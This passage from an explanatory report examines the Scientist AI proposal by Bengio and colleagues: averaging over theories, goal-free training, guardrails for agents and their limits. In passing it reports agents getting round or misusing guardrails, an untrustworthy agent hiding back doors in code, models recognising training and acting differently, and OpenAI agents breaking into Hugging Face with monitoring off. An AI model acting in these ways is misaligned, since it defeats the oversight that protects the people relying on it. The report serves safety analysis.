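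Scientist AI would also be trained on different data from a language model. A language model learns to continue text as a person might, so it can pick up people's lies and ambitions along with their knowledge. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes first turning most text into records of who said what. For example, a record might state that the Flat Earth Society's website claimed in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards. The record is true even though the claim is false, and the system estimates the probability of the claim separately. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations would enter the data as facts.

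### A worked example of averaging

The inference machine aims to calculate

P(*y* | *x*, *D*) = Σ P(*y* | *x*, theory) × P(theory | *D*)

where *y* is a possible answer, *x* the question and its context, and *D* the data. The sum runs over all the theories. The weight of each theory, P(theory | *D*), is proportional to its starting weight times the probability it gives to the data.

Suppose an AI agent wants to install a software patch on a hospital's servers, and earlier patches have sometimes caused outages. Theory A blames a faulty machine that the hospital has since replaced. Theory B blames a conflict with the hospital's database and takes two more bits to describe, so it starts with a quarter of A's weight. All the numbers are invented:

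| | Theory A | Theory B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability it gives to the past outages | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Product of the two | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Weight after seeing the data | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Chance that the new patch causes an outage | 1% | 40% |

The averaged chance of an outage is

2/3 × 0.01 + 1/3 × 0.40 = 0.14

or 14%. A system that simply picked the likelier theory would report 1%. If the hospital accepts at most a 5% risk, the average stops the patch and the single best theory lets it through.

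The method works only if the world model finds theory B. Otherwise the system would report 1% with unjustified confidence. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. They would give the system all the theories that human scientists have proposed, but they admit that nobody can guarantee it has found every good one.

### Why its designers expect no goals

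Training rewards most current models for the effects of their answers, such as a high rating from a person. Scientist AI would learn only to match the probabilities that follow from a fixed set of data. Its developers could not reward it, or choose between versions of it, based on what its answers caused in the world. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariant training. The system could still predict the consequences of an action, including the release of its own answer, but its training would not reward it for causing them.

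The design also gives the system little choice in its answers. Almost every question has a single correct probability given the data and the starting weights, so a system that reports it accurately cannot choose its answers to steer events. The exception is a question that assumes something impossible. Any answer to it would be equally valid, so the system should reject it. The system also keeps no memory between questions where it could store a long-term plan.

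A theory could still contain a hidden agenda. Bengio and colleagues reply that an agenda makes a theory longer, and that ten extra bits cut its starting weight by a factor of 1,024. Ten observations that the longer theory makes twice as likely as the shorter one does would cancel that reduction, so their argument depends more on their second claim, that an agenda would make a theory's predictions worse. They say the threat of hidden agendas needs more research.

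The 2026 paper adds a theorem about what training might produce by accident. It sorts possible Predictors, as the paper calls the question-answering system, into bands with similar training error. The chance of getting a dangerous one is at most

*C* × *R*

where *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

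Nobody can calculate *C* or *R* for a real system. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, harm occurs only if a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot wrongly approves 100 replies to each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and all were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. But real errors may share a cause. For example, a Predictor that underestimated the harm of flattery could make most of them. The theorem does not assume independence, but the example does, so it may understate the probability of harm.

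### Three proposed uses

In scientific research, the system would suggest the experiments most likely to show which theory is right. In the hospital example, engineers could install the patch on a test copy of the servers. If the patch caused an outage there, the weight of theory B would rise from 33% to 95%. If three separate test installations went well, the estimated risk on the real servers would fall from 14% to just under 5%, and engineers could install the patch there. The system would choose the test, people would run it, and the system would interpret the result.

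As a guardrail, Scientist AI would check each action an AI agent proposes. It would estimate the chance that the action breaks a safety rule under at least one of several plausible readings of the rule, and block the action if that chance was too high. Bengio and colleagues say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent could find a way around it.

Checking actions one by one can miss a danger that builds up. An agent that takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.1% chance of causing harm, has a 63% chance of causing harm at least once. The guardrail therefore needs a limit for the whole task as well as for each action. The agent may also misuse the forecast. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes an agent that received another system's forecast of zero risk, assumed it had met all the conditions for acting,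 and went ahead.

A guardrail might have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, since almost any reading of a safety rule forbids such a break-in. But a better predictor would not have helped if OpenAI had left it off during the test, as it did with its monitoring software.

The third use is to find out whether and how anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent. Bengio and colleagues fear that an untrustworthy agent given this job could hide back doors in the code it proposed. Ban RSI's broad definition would forbid this use, and the campaign's exemption for safety research probably would not cover it, because the work could make AI more capable.

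### Results and plans

Most of the published case for Scientist AI is still theoretical:

| Part of the design | Evidence or plan |
|---|---|
| Turning text into records of who said what | Published requirements, but no complete method |
| Learning many weighted theories with a neural network | Experiments on small, specialised problems |
| Using several theories to block harmful actions | A test in a simple simulated game |
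| Making dangerous Predictors rare | A theorem whose main premises remain unproved |
| Training the main components at scale | A plan, with computing power donated by Nvidia |

The game appears in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), a forerunner of the proposal. An agent repeatedly chose between options with unknown rewards, and a harmful choice could kill it. The agent never died under a strict guardrail that averaged over theories, but it often died under looser settings. The test supports the principle of averaging, but the hard part in a hospital or a company is finding the right theories.

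LawZero also reports experiments on existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion weights. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it read one of several sentences, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. Since developers sometimes use one of these disturbances in training, a model might be able to recognise when it is being trained and might then behave differently. The experiments are evidence of a problem with today's models and did not test Scientist AI.

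In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation from Nvidia to help train and evaluate the main components at scale. The 2025 plan was to adapt an existing language model as a guardrail in the short term. This would be quicker but give weaker assurance, because the model would already have learned to imitate people. The full system would need to be trained from scratch.

### Whether good prediction needs goals

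Very good prediction may require something like an agent. Gwern's point that a system answers better when it can direct its own work applies to Scientist AI too, since it has to decide which theories to explore. Scientist AI's training also largely rules out rewards for completing tasks, which have driven much recent progress.

Bengio and colleagues answer that a search for a better explanation need not involve any preference about the world. A separate program called the scaffold, with written and audited rules, could run searches and use tools. Any trained part that chose between tools would be scored on the accuracy of the answer, regardless of what happened afterwards. They concede that a goal-seeking process could still form inside the network and produce plausible explanations for its answers. They expect that such a process would either be detectable in those explanations or require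 the coordinated errors that their theorem treats as rare. But some of what a network has learned may never appear in words, so reading its explanations cannot rule out such a process.

The separation would be hard to maintain in a business. Suppose a company trains five versions, tries each with customers and keeps the one that brings in the most subscriptions. Even if it trained each version correctly, it has selected a system for its effects on people. Companies normally improve products this way, but this kind of selection is incompatible with consequence-invariant training. An outside inspector would need to see both how the company trained the released version and how it chose that version.

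### Predictors inside agents

A user can turn a predictor into an agent, just as a small program can turn a language model into one. The user asks what someone with a certain goal would do next, has a program carry out the answer, and includes the result in the next question. The repeated questions provide the memory and goal that the model lacks.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and propose that another copy of Scientist AI check each question and answer for harm. They say technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties. Their 2026 safety argument leaves out deliberate misuse and agents built around the Predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one layer of protection, alongside independent checks and controls on the rest of the system.

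The design can still be useful inside an agent. If the agent's goal is written in a program that people can read, an inspector is more likely to find it than if it is spread across billions of weights. This helps with accidents, but not with a user who wants the agent to do harm.

### Approximate answers

Exact averaging is impossible for most real questions. To work out from wet grass whether it has rained, a system must also consider snow, sprinklers and every combination of other causes. Just 100 unknowns that can each be true or false have about 10^30 combinations.

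Bengio and colleagues would train the inference machine to approximate the result, and they expect it to get closer to the correct probabilities as computing power increases. This would be an advantage if it held, since they argue that more computing power can make today's models more prone to deception. But the guarantee applies only in the limit, so after any finite amount of training the system could still be confidently wrong on rare questions, which are often the ones where safety matters most.

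The proposed remedy is a margin for error. If the hospital accepts a 5% risk and the estimate could be off by two percentage points, the guardrail should block any action with an estimated risk above 3%. This would also block more harmless actions. When the uncertainty is large, the system gives no answer, which is safe only if doing nothing is safe. A doctor in an emergency may need the best available guess.

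Some questions have no single answer because the forecast changes the outcome. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail, while a forecast that it will survive may also come true. The Predictor can estimate what would follow from each forecast, but the scaffold has to select which one to publish. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests considering the highest plausible estimate of harm in such cases, then releasing the answer, withholding it or deferring the decision. Someone still has to write the rules for that choice, so part of the responsibility moves from the model to the people who run it.

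### Competition with agents

Customers may prefer a system that completes tasks, as they have with coding agents. Bengio and colleagues reply that a complete system can still search databases and run programs, as long as the scaffold takes the actions and the Predictor remains honest. Acting through a scaffold makes the design more competitive but brings back many of the risks of an agent, and their safety argument does not yet cover such a system.

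The design has better prospects as a guardrail, because companies could buy it to use with their agents. But if checking an action takes as much computing as choosing it, the guardrail doubles the computing bill, and companies in a hurry will be tempted to check only some actions. A legal duty to check dangerous actions would remove the advantage careless companies gain by skipping those checks.

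LawZero also has to keep up with the agents it wants to check. The CAN$300 million from the two governments is less than a third of the $1 billion a year in research spending at which California's SB 27 would start to apply. If the best agents are far more capable than the best Scientist AI, Scientist AI will not meet its designers' condition for a guardrail.

### Benefits that need action

A working Scientist AI could provide many of the benefits of general AI. It could suggest causes for a disease, estimate the risks of a treatment, propose a proof for people to check, or find the experiment that would best settle a dispute. Medical research might lose little by using an AI that does not act, because a clinical trial takes years whether a person or an AI decides to start it.

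The loss would be greater where the benefit comes from acting quickly and often. The funding agency ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes "AI Scientists", which, despite the similar name, are systems connected to automated laboratories that propose an experiment, run it, process the result and start again. A system that only predicts could choose the experiments, but a person or a scaffold would have to start each one. The same applies to long programming jobs and to defending a network against an attack that unfolds in seconds.

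Much of the lost capability would return if a scaffold could act with the guardrail's approval. A law that permitted only predictors would forbid this. Permitting agents with a trustworthy guardrail would keep more of the benefits, but nobody has yet shown that such a guardrail works at scale.

### Publishing the weights

Publishing the weights of a very capable Scientist AI would probably be unsafe. The guardrail and scaffold are separate from the Predictor, so anyone who downloaded the weights could run the model without them. They could also fine-tune the model with rewards for achieving a goal, which would undo the training meant to keep it free of goals. Bengio and colleagues warn that even without such changes, someone could use its theories to design a biological weapon or political propaganda. The system's accuracy and honesty would make it more useful for these purposes.

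A hosted service could keep the guardrail in place and still let outside scientists use the model. For people who need weights, the developers could train smaller models on a single subject, an approach Bengio and colleagues suggest for research. A model trained only on battery materials could be safe to publish after testing, and a laboratory could run it offline. A model trained on viruses would need much more caution, even if it were very narrow.
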